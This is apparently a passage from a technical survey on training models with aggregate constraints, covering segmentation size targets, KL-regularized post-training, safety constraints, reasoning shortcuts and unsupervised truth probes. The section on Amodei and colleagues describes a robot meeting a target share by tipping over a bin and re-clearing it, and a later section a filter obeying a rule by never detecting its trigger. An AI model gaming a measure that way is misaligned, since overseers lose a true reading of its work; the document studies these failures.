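The individual sizes in these experiments came from full outlines, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Approximate Size Targets Are Sufficient for Accurate Semantic Segmentation*, Fan, Zhang and Boykov (2025) asked people to estimate sizes directly, by counting squares on a grid laid over the image. This took 9 to 15 seconds per image, with average errors of 12% to 20%. Their loss is KL(v ‖ S̄), where v holds the estimated share of each class and S̄ is the network's average prediction over all pixels. It becomes infinite if a class in v gets no probability, so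 the network can't leave an object out. A second term favours boundaries that follow visible edges.

With human estimates, this network scored 88.0% on cats, 84.5% on dogs and 86.4% on birds, 2.4 to 3.6 points lower than with training on full outlines. For all 20 classes, they added random errors averaging 8% to the true sizes, and the network reached 72.7% on VOC's validation images. On the heart scans, their loss beat a penalty like that of Kervadec and colleagues even when the sizes were off by 64% on average. That penalty used only minimum sizes for the target and the background, so it had less information about each image.

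Knowing a region's size is not always enough to train a network to outline it. In *Learning to Segment using Summary Statistics and Weak Supervision*, Kulkarni, Raff and Oates (2026) wanted to help medical researchers who had kept the relative size of a region but thrown away the outlines. They tested their method on public ultrasound and CT images, calculating the sizes from the outlines supplied with them. Their network learned to give every pixel nearly the same probability, equal to the target ratio, just as a constant answer can satisfy an average constraint on a bag of images. They added a loss that rewards confident predictions and gave the network some pixels from inside each region, taken from a shrunken version of the true outline. This produced usable outlines for objects that stand out visually. In one CT scan, however, the network marked the kidney instead of the tumour, with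 an IoU of 7%, because the kidney was more distinct and similar in size.

### What tags are for now

Scores on VOC's validation images have risen from 35.3% for the 2015 network with tags to nearly 90%. Much of this gain comes from models that other researchers had already trained on very large datasets. *DiCLIP* (2026) combines a model of images and captions with an image generator and reaches 78.8%. *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) segments images without training any network. It uses an existing model to find the outlines of objects, then labels each object by comparing it with examples from the training images. To prepare these examples, it sets the score of every class missing from an image's tags to minus infinity, which is the strict form of the 2015 rule for absent classes.

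Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM3), which outlines whatever a short text prompt names, scores 83.5% on VOC without adaptation. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) raised this to 89.5% by training a small add-on with tags alone. They found that SAM3 usually draws accurate outlines but confuses similar classes or misses objects. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, keeping SAM3's outlines and correcting only their labels would add 47 points. Tags mainly correct which objects SAM3 recognizes, whereas in 2015 they had to teach a network where objects were.

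Size constraints are still useful where pretrained models work less well. *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) adapts a pretrained model to medical images using boxes drawn around the target. The area of the box sets a minimum and maximum for the predicted size, and a direct penalty discourages predictions outside this range.

### Supervising agents with aggregate facts

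In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed using this kind of information to oversee AI agents. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside lost phones, but can't ask about every object. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after examining the result for several hours, which nobody can do for every training run.

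One of their suggestions is to have the agent learn from rewards on a small fraction of its runs. Another, which they call distant supervision, is to provide "some useful information about the system's decisions in the aggregate", or noisy hints about the correct evaluations. For example, the robot's designer might know that about one object in fifty is worth keeping.

For facts about aggregates, the paper cites work on generalized expectation criteria by Mann and McCallum (2010) and Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008). Its example, in which a system learns that sentences contain at least one noun on average, is similar to the verb constraint. For noisy hints, it cites DeepDive, a system in which users write rules that each generate many weak labels, and a 2015 thesis by Gupta on extending an initial set of labelling rules. It also cites language-processing papers by Go and colleagues (2009)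 and Mintz and colleagues (2009). The reference list does not include Ganchev and colleagues' article on posterior regularization.

Amodei and colleagues warn that agents receive feedback more interactively and may violate the assumption that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. A robot's actions affect what it encounters next, whereas changing an image's label doesn't affect which images follow. If the robot is keeping too many objects, it could bring the share it keeps down to one in fifty by tipping over a waste bin and clearing up the wrappers again, without getting any better at recognizing phones.

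The calculation is also harder for a run of connected actions. A program can reweight images one at a time, but here it would need to estimate how likely each choice is to lead to an acceptable run, as with the first word of a generated text. Estimates from small samples are also less reliable, because a thousand consecutive decisions in one office contain less independent information than a thousand unrelated photographs.

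Researchers have since applied parts of this idea. Khalifa and colleagues' method sets proportions for a language model's text, but it samples each text independently and so avoids the difficulty that the 2016 paper raised. Constrained reinforcement learning, which is older than the proposal, handles connected actions. It limits the average of some measured quantity over an agent's runs, and a common approach raises a multiplier while the average exceeds the limit. This is an expectation constraint on behaviour, and training accounts for how actions affect later situations. But the agent normally also receives a reward that evaluates its work, whereas Amodei and colleagues wanted aggregate facts to make up for evaluations that are too expensive to provide often.

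## The link to reinforcement learning and language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. Developers use it to post-train language models, which means adjusting them after they have learned from a large amount of text. Each action is then a response to a prompt. The training objective often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as a copy of the model from before this stage. With that penalty, the optimal model under the objective has the same formula as the projected distribution q.

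### One formula for constraints and rewards

*Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the match. The method replaces the constraint features with a score f(y) that is higher for better outputs, and looks for the distribution q that minimizes

KL(q ‖ p) − α E_q[f]

where p is the network's distribution and α is a positive weight. For a constraint on an average, f is −φ and α is the multiplier λ. The bound b has disappeared because, with a fixed multiplier, it only adds a constant. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

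q(y) = p(y) exp( α f(y) ) / Z

In reinforcement learning, where a policy is a model that chooses actions, f is the reward, p is the old policy and q is the new one. Hu and colleagues point out that relative entropy policy search, an algorithm from 2010, minimizes the same expression. The KL term stops the policy from changing too quickly.

The usual objective for post-training a language model π is to maximize

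J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Dividing by −β gives KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/β) E_π[r], which is the earlier expression with α = 1/β. For each prompt, the best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well. The expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so the objective has only one maximum.

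A language model could in principle match π* exactly, because choosing a token always adds that token to the text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same result for complete runs of an agent. The match may fail if the outcome of an action is partly random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that is open half the time. Reweighting complete runs by their reward favours those in which the shortcut happened to be open, but no policy can make it open more often.

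### A fixed weight and a solved multiplier

Suppose a language model writes about a woman in 10% of its biographies and the designer wants 50%. Let f be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. Reweighting multiplies the odds of a woman by e^α, and the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 1, so the multiplier is ln 9, or 2.20. The cost is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats

In reinforcement learning, the designer normally sets β by hand, which fixes the weight 1/β but not the resulting proportion:

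| Weight on the reward | Biographies of women | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 2.20 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 86% | 1.58 |

The right weight also depends on the model's initial proportion. If the model already writes about women in 30% of its biographies of novelists, a weight of 2.20 raises this to 79%, whereas a multiplier of only 0.85 is needed to reach 50%. A fixed weight is reasonable when the designer wants as much of something as possible, such as correct answers. When the designer wants a specific proportion, solving for the multiplier avoids trial and error.

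### How the training differs

In posterior regularization, the reference p is the network being trained, so it changes every round. Post-training often keeps the reference fixed. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), for example, the reference is the model as it was just after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns from example answers.

A moving reference can be risky when the weight is fixed. If the biography model matched q exactly after each round, and the next round started from there with the same weight of 2.20, the share of women would go from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then 99%. If the multiplier were instead solved for in each round, the second round would change nothing because the model would already meet the requirement. The method of Hu and his co-authors uses a fixed weight, so the network's ordinary training objective has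 to limit this drift.

The two kinds of training also fit the network in opposite directions. Substituting π* into the reinforcement-learning objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Maximizing J therefore minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), whereas the fitting step of posterior regularization minimizes KL(q ‖ p_θ). A network that can represent the target exactly will match it under either, but otherwise the results can differ greatly. Suppose half the target's replies are formal and half are informal, and a network writes only the formal ones. KL(π ‖ π*) is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(π* ‖ π) is infinite. Reinforcement learning can thus produce a network that covers only part of the target, while posterior regularization pushes the network to cover all of it. However, reinforcement learning needs only samples from the network itself, which are much easier to get than samples from q.

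Hu and his co-authors used the reinforcement-learning direction, KL(p_θ ‖ q), for image generators that produce images without computing their probabilities. They showed that, when q comes from the current network, the gradient of this divergence equals the gradient of −α E_{p_θ}[f]. The step therefore just increases the average score, because the KL penalty contributes nothing at that point, when the network is still identical to its reference.

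Besides the direction of the divergence, another possible reason why post-trained models give less varied answers is that training updates spread across contexts. Tomihari found that the internal representations of different texts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. As a result, when a sampled token receives a positive reward, one component of the update raises that token's probability more than any other's, even in unrelated contexts. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, such updates raise their probability further. A second component, which depends on how the representations change, can distinguish between contexts better.

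Finally, the reward may itself come from a trained model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The standard assumption is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ))

Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would change neither these probabilities nor π*. So a requirement such as "an average score of at least 3" has no fixed meaning, unlike "at least one verb". The score requirement has to be set relative to something else, such as the reference model's average score.

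### Learning the constraint from data

Hu and his co-authors used the match to import a technique from reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. In the same way, their method learns part of the constraint by adjusting f so that q gives real data a higher likelihood. The gradient is

α ( E_data[∇f] − E_q[∇f] )

which raises the score of real examples and lowers the score of samples from q. A simpler approach would be to adjust f to maximize E_q[f], but this would train the constraint to approve of whatever the model already produces.

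Their main test was to take a photograph of a person and generate an image of the same person in a different pose. The constraint uses a second network, which labels each pixel as head, legs and so on, and f is high when the body parts in the generated image match those in the true one. In one version, this labelling network stayed as it was after training on another dataset. In another, it continued to learn along with the generator. People also ranked the results on 200 test cases:

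| Version | Similarity to the true image | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.676 | 3% |
| Fixed constraint | 0.679 | 12% |
| Learned constraint | 0.727 | 77% |

The fixed constraint barely helped, partly because the labelling network was trained on a different kind of photograph. Most of the improvement seems to come from letting the constraint adapt. When the researchers updated f with the generator's own samples instead of samples from q, similarity was still 0.716, which preserved about three-quarters of the full method's gain over the fixed constraint. Specialized systems had reached 0.747 and 0.762, though on different test images.

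The gains on text were small. The task was to complete film-review sentences with missing passages, and the constraint scored how well another network could recover the original passage from the completed sentence. Perplexity fell from 30.3 to 28.7, and people ranked the output best in 24% of cases, up from 19%. The simpler way of learning f raised perplexity to 31.3 and lowered the share ranked best to 15%.

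Both constraints compare the output with a known correct answer, so they are closer to an improved loss function for labelled data than to a rule such as "at least one verb", which can replace labels.

### Setting proportions in a language model's text

Khalifa and colleagues, whose method estimates multipliers from samples, applied it in 2020 to a version of GPT-2 that writes biographies. One run had a single requirement, that half the biographies be about women. In another, they imposed four requirements on professions together:

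| Subject | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |

Every proportion moved toward its target, but the large increases fell well short. Part of the reason may be that the search for multipliers stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01, so it could accept a multiplier that gave only 40% women. This can't explain the result for science, which missed its target by 20 points, so the trained model must have differed substantially from q in that case.

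Another experiment shows that q is hard to fit, even with exact samples from it. The researchers generated a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. The version that best predicted held-out samples used the word in only 56% of the texts it generated. Further training raised this figure, but the model began to memorize its training texts.

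They also compared their method with KL-regularized reinforcement learning on 17 strict requirements, such as containing a given word or being positive in tone. Reinforcement learning satisfied the requirements slightly more often but was less stable and gave less varied text. When the requirement was a very positive tone, 4,418 of its 10,000 samples were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism. The exact solution π* would not repeat one sentence this often, because texts with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities, so the training had evidently ended far from its optimum.

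### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) centres on the distinction between choosing a target distribution and reaching it. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several texts if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not restore variety.

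Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior when the penalty is included. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each text. In the biography example, the prior odds that a biography is about a woman are 1 to 9, and the evidence favours women by a factor of 9, so the posterior odds are even. Training is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with a simpler distribution. On this view, a post-trained model can fail either because the posterior doesn't describe the desired behaviour or because training approximates it poorly. The repeated sentence about journalism is an example of poor approximation.

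Korbak and his co-authors also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without the divergence term leads to degenerate text, while the method of Khalifa and his co-authors minimizes a divergence, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and works well. Although a translator or summarizer may need only one good output, Korbak and his co-authors argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because the single most probable output is often poor.

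They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. In the biography example, the factor of 9 comes from the designer's target of 50%, so it is not evidence in the ordinary sense. An expectation constraint is a way of calculating that factor.

They also say that the theory doesn't yet explain why, in RLHF experiments, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* gives this relation when rewards under the reference model are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is s, a weight of α raises the mean reward by αs² at a divergence of α²s²/2, so the gain is s√(2KL). Real training runs need not follow this curve, since the model may be far from π* at every step.

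### Safety constraints with solved multipliers

A single reward often has to cover qualities that conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, keep the usual objective for helpfulness but require the average safety score g to exceed the reference model's by a margin b. The best policy is

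π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) + λ g(y)) / β ) / Z

Suppose the reference model gives a risky answer 60% of the time and a safe one 40%, the reward is 1 for a risky answer and 0 for a safe one, and β is 1. Without the constraint, training would raise the share of risky answers to 80%. If g is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a risky one, a margin of 0.5 over the reference model requires 90% of answers to be safe. The multiplier is then 3.6, because it must both offset the reward and raise the share of safe answers from 40% to 90%.

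Earlier methods alternated between updating the language model and updating λ, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. Huang and colleagues observed that the dual depends only on the reference model and the two scores. A program can therefore sample responses once, solve for λ, and then train the model once with r + λg as its reward. It can also reuse the samples to find λ for a different margin.

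They tested this with one safety constraint on a version of Alpaca-7B that sometimes gives unsafe answers. They solved for λ using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, for eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4 on the safety model's scale. They then trained the model with a form of direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using preferences generated from r + λg. The safety score improved by about as much as the dual had predicted, and the trained models nearly met their constraints. Larger multipliers made the models safer but less helpful, both on these scores and in comparisons by GPT-4 Turbo.

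The close prediction is good evidence that solving for λ in advance works. It is less direct evidence of safety, because the same safety model was used to set the constraint, help generate the preferences and measure the result. Huang and his co-authors prove that the shortfall in true safety is at most proportional to the safety model's error. But they define that error on responses from the reference model, so it may not reflect mistakes on responses that only the trained model produces often.

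### More multipliers, or limits on each step

The safety constraint also averages over prompts, so very safe answers to some can offset unsafe answers to others. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning. Limiting the loss on every example, instead of the average loss, requires a separate multiplier for each example instead of one for the whole dataset. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds constraints to the usual KL-regularized objective, with one multiplier for each pair of responses that people have compared. The log-probability of the preferred response must exceed that of the rejected one by a set margin. Because this limits log-probabilities instead of the average of a feature, the simple exponential formula no longer gives the solution.

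Some methods still update the multipliers during training. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this while training a classifier to detect false content from language models. After each update to the classifier, the program takes one step of the search for λ, whereas a projection would run that search to the end. This adds just one number per constraint and needs no samples in advance, but Huang and his co-authors note that such alternating updates do not always converge.

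A constraint can also limit the KL divergence itself. *TROLL* (2025) keeps each update of a language model close to the previous policy. If the updated probabilities for the next token, π̃, are too far from the old ones, the program projects them onto the distributions within a divergence ε of the old policy. The solution is

π ∝ ( π̃ × π_old^η )^(1/(1+η))

where the multiplier η comes from a dual problem. If the old policy gave a token 50% and the update gives it 90%, η = 1 brings it back to 75%. This is the same geometric mean that made two classifiers agree. The reference moves with each update, but the bound limits how far the policy can go in one step.

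### Behaviour the reference model rarely shows

The formula for π* can turn a very rare behaviour into a common one. With a reward of 1 for the behaviour and a weight of 10, a probability of 0.48% becomes 99%. Training may never reach 99%, because the model learns only from the responses it samples.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. They measured how often each model produced it in 10,000 samples before and after training:

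| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed completely at first. After fine-tuning raised its starting probability of producing the quotation to 42.8%, reinforcement learning raised that probability to 100%, so the model's size mattered less than whether it ever produced the quotation at all.

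A more detailed reward can help. When the reward depended on how close the text was to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on one competition mathematics problem. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for five key steps raised it to 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Their evidence supports this for behaviour that is rare but measurable. When they first trained the mathematics model away from the correct answer, until it gave that answer 0% of the time, it then earned more partial credit during reinforcement learning but never solved the problem. Giving partial credit also required them to know the steps of the solution.

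The same study shows how far training can depart from the formula when the reward carries no information. A random reward has the same average for every response, so the exact solution is the reference model. But when the researchers trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a set of school problems fell from 86% to about 32%. With 10,000 varied prompts, its scores on general knowledge and instruction following also collapsed. A version of Qwen that was already strong at mathematics improved at it when trained with random rewards on a small set of mathematics prompts. Clay and his co-authors explain that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to answer, right or wrong.

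### Sampling from the reweighted model

These problems arise when we train a network to match a target. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and sample from the target directly. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) does this to limit how often a model's responses contain a false claim.

A second language model estimates how likely each claim is to be correct, given the ones before it, and the program multiplies these estimates to score the response. It discards responses that score below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. It sets the threshold using prompts whose responses already have accuracy labels, choosing the lowest value that keeps the average error within the limit after a small safety correction. Choosing the threshold plays the same role as solving for a multiplier. The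 filter uses only estimated scores, but the limit applies to actual errors, so a poor scorer makes the filter stricter without invalidating the limit.

Since a model may have no acceptable response to some prompts, the method mixes in "I don't know" with an initial probability of 10%. If 8 of 20 sampled responses pass the threshold, the program declines to answer with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 22%. If only one passes, the probability rises to 69%, and if none pass, the program always declines.

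The tests used Llama-3.3-70B to generate 20 responses to each of 682 biography requests and 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 supplied the accuracy labels. On the biographies, the new method kept the error rate within the limit at every level tested. An earlier method, which deletes doubtful claims from a finished response, also stayed within the limit. But in mathematics, deleting a step often ruins the argument, and the earlier method very often left solutions incomplete when at least 60% of responses had to be free of errors. Among the answers the new method did give, the share of complete solutions rose as the limit became stricter.

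The results on biographies were less favourable. The new method's answers were more complete and helpful at strict limits, but it declined to answer more often, and GPT-5.4 rated a heavily edited biography above no biography. Its biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct.

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average across prompts when the program draws its answer from a finite set of sampled responses. For the model's full distribution, the guarantee holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity. Like other methods that discard samples, this one becomes inefficient when good responses are rare.

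## When the constraint is met and the model is still wrong

If 3 of 10 emails are spam, knowing that total rules out 904 of the 1,024 possible labellings, but only one of the remaining 120 is right. A constraint on the average number of spam emails is looser still, because it also permits mixtures of labellings with other totals.

A model can satisfy the constraint and still label examples wrongly. Enforcing the constraint more strongly wouldn't help, because the model already satisfies it, so something else has to pick out the right labelling. This differs from the failures where q satisfies the constraint but the model does not, or where a network trained with a rule barely learns it.

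### What else can pick out the right answer

More constraints can shorten the list of possible labellings. If the designer also knows that all the spam came from unknown senders, and five of the ten emails did, 10 labellings remain. Labelling one of the three spam emails then leaves 6. But the list grows very fast with the number of emails. With 300 spam emails among 1,000, about 10²⁶⁴ labellings fit the total, so the choice among them depends mostly on the model.

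A model that assigns probabilities to the emails themselves picks the grouping with the highest likelihood, so it tends to group emails with similar words. This works well if spam has its own vocabulary. But suppose that three genuine emails are in Spanish and the other seven emails are in English. The model may then group the emails by language, and calling the Spanish ones spam satisfies the constraint exactly. In a medical example from Hughes and colleagues, a topic model of patient records may find topics about common conditions such as diabetes, which may not help a clinician predict the outcome of sleep therapy. A few labels may not correct this, because every record contributes to the likelihood and only a few have labels. The labels therefore need more weight when a smaller share of the records is labelled.

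The model's structure can also rule out some of the 120 labellings. A classifier that looks only at a few words has to give the same label to any two emails that contain the same ones, whereas a network large enough to memorize the emails can produce all 120 labellings. Without labels, that network also has no likelihood to distinguish them, so the result depends on its starting weights and on which differences between emails are easiest to learn. If the starting weights rank the emails badly, the projection doesn't correct the ranking, because it multiplies every email's odds by the same factor.

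### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A neurosymbolic predictor combines a neural network with a logical rule. The network recognizes concepts in the input, such as a red light or a pedestrian, and the rule turns them into a label, such as "stop". Usually the training data contain only the labels, so the concepts c are hidden variables, like the tags in unsupervised tagging. One way to train the network is to minimize

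−log Σ_{c consistent with y} p_θ(c | x)

For a strict rule, the semantic loss equals the penalty in posterior regularization. It is zero when the network puts all its probability on concepts that lead to the correct label y, even if those concepts are not the ones in the image.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts the right labels using the wrong concepts. In their example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian still stops the car correctly. Training does not penalize this mistake, even if the images cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance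 would then fail to stop for pedestrians too.

There can be a huge number of shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. If each input shows its concepts unambiguously and these determine the label, the network gets every training label right whenever

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

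Marconato and colleagues count the functions α that meet this condition. One of their tasks has three yes-or-no concepts, and the label is whether the number of yeses is odd. Four of the eight combinations have an odd number and four have an even number, so for each combination the network can report any of four without changing the label. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 functions, only one of which is correct. For each of three training methods, they collected 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All 90 had learned a shortcut, even though the training data included all eight combinations.

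Restricting the network solved this problem. If the same small network handles each concept separately, it can only keep the answer, reverse it, always output yes or always output no. Reversing all three answers turns an odd number of yeses into an even one, so only the correct function fits the labels. With this kind of restriction, none of the networks learned a shortcut. The restriction also worked for adding two handwritten digits when training included every pair of digits, a task where between 83% and 100% of networks learned shortcuts without it.

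Whether shortcuts exist thus depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the functions that the network can represent. In another experiment, training used only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Handling each digit separately was no longer enough to prevent shortcuts. For example, a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 7 with 8 still gets the correct sum of 12 for both 4 + 8 and 5 + 7.

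The researchers tried three additions to training: labels for some of the digits, a penalty for not using all digits equally often, and a penalty if a second network could not reconstruct the image from the recognized digit and its handwriting style. They tested these with the semantic loss and with two other ways of training with a rule, DeepProbLog, which uses probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use soft logic. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing the digits, in per cent:

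| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the F1 scores for the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 even though nearly every digit was wrong, so the errors could not be detected from the sums' accuracy. The best combination also differed for each method, so it is hard to recommend one in advance.

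Adding a second rule about the same concepts was more reliable. A sum of 5 fits six ordered pairs of digits, but only 2 and 3 also have a product of 6. In a task with only three pairs of digits, the F1 score for the digits was zero after training on sums, between 38 and 78 after training on products, and above 98 after training on both. But a designer can't always find a second task that depends on the same concepts.

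On real driving scenes, the remedies helped less. DeepProbLog achieved an F1 score of 71.4 on the car's actions but 39.4 on the 21 underlying concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels did not help with the concepts behind "turn left", because annotators had marked these as absent in many scenes where the car could turn left.

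The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that shortcuts are harmless if users need only accurate labels that obey the rule. Shortcuts become a problem when people reuse the concepts elsewhere or rely on them to explain a decision.

### Recent work on shortcuts

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Suppose each label gives only the last digit of the sum of two digits. A network can then read every digit as five higher, wrapping around after 9 so that 7 becomes 2, and every label still fits.

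Shortcuts also arise when the constraints fall into unconnected groups. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are 10 ways to read the digits in the first sum and 6 in the second, so 60 readings fit. Labelling the 4 also settles the 5 but leaves the 3 and the 2 open. Here a designer needs one label per group, and the choice of digits to label matters more than the number labelled.

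Two related methods use a few concept labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compare each input with a handful of labelled ones and report significantly better concepts on both the even-and-odd digits and the driving scenes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to choose among concept assignments that satisfy the constraint equally well. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* instead uses weighted background statements, which can work only if they distinguish the intended concepts from the alternatives.

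There is still no general solution. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) derived conditions that guarantee a network will recover both the intended concepts and the rule that links them to labels. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

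A network may also satisfy a rule by never predicting the condition that triggers it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) discusses rules of the form "if P, then Q", which hold whenever P is false. For example, a spam filter can obey the rule that every email with a forged sender is spam by never detecting a forged sender. This is most likely when the rule is the main source of supervision, which is also when designers have most reason to use one. Requiring the filter to label a minimum share of senders as forged would rule out this solution, though the filter could still pick the wrong emails.

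### Truth as a consistency constraint

Some methods for language models use a logical constraint with no labels at all. People can't always check whether an answer is true, but they know that a statement and its negation can't both be. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues used this fact to look for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier, or probe, takes the activations for each text and gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the texts are true. Training the probe minimizes

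(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The language model does not change. Burns and colleagues named the method contrast-consistent search, or CCS.

Neither they nor the researchers who developed the later methods below call their work posterior regularization, and these methods don't project onto a constraint set. Like posterior regularization, though, the methods use a constraint in place of labels, so the question of what else satisfies the constraint applies here too.

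Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model were likely to have this consistency. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have it. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. With ten questions, all 1,024 sets of answers can satisfy the constraint, whereas knowing the number of spam emails excluded most labellings. A real probe is a simple function of the activations and can't represent every property, but the loss does not favour truth over the other properties the probe can represent.

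Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained probes to classify film reviews from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

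The researchers acknowledge that random words are an artificial test, but real text often contains other people's opinions. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general position without giving her answer to each question. Her unusual view was about companies, and for texts on that topic, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion.

The constraint may also contribute little when CCS succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues found that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most without using the constraint, made predictions similar to those of CCS. If the constraint does contribute little, CCS works only when truth is the most prominent difference between the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately,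 so that features such as Alice's opinion stand out less.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second criterion to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the language model can predict from one another. For each example, the model sees the other examples with their labels in its prompt and assigns a probability to this example's label. The score for the whole set is

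α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − number of inconsistent pairs

For example, two different answers to the same maths problem are inconsistent if both are labelled "correct". The search starts from about eight random labels. It then adds or revises labels one at a time, repairs inconsistencies, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

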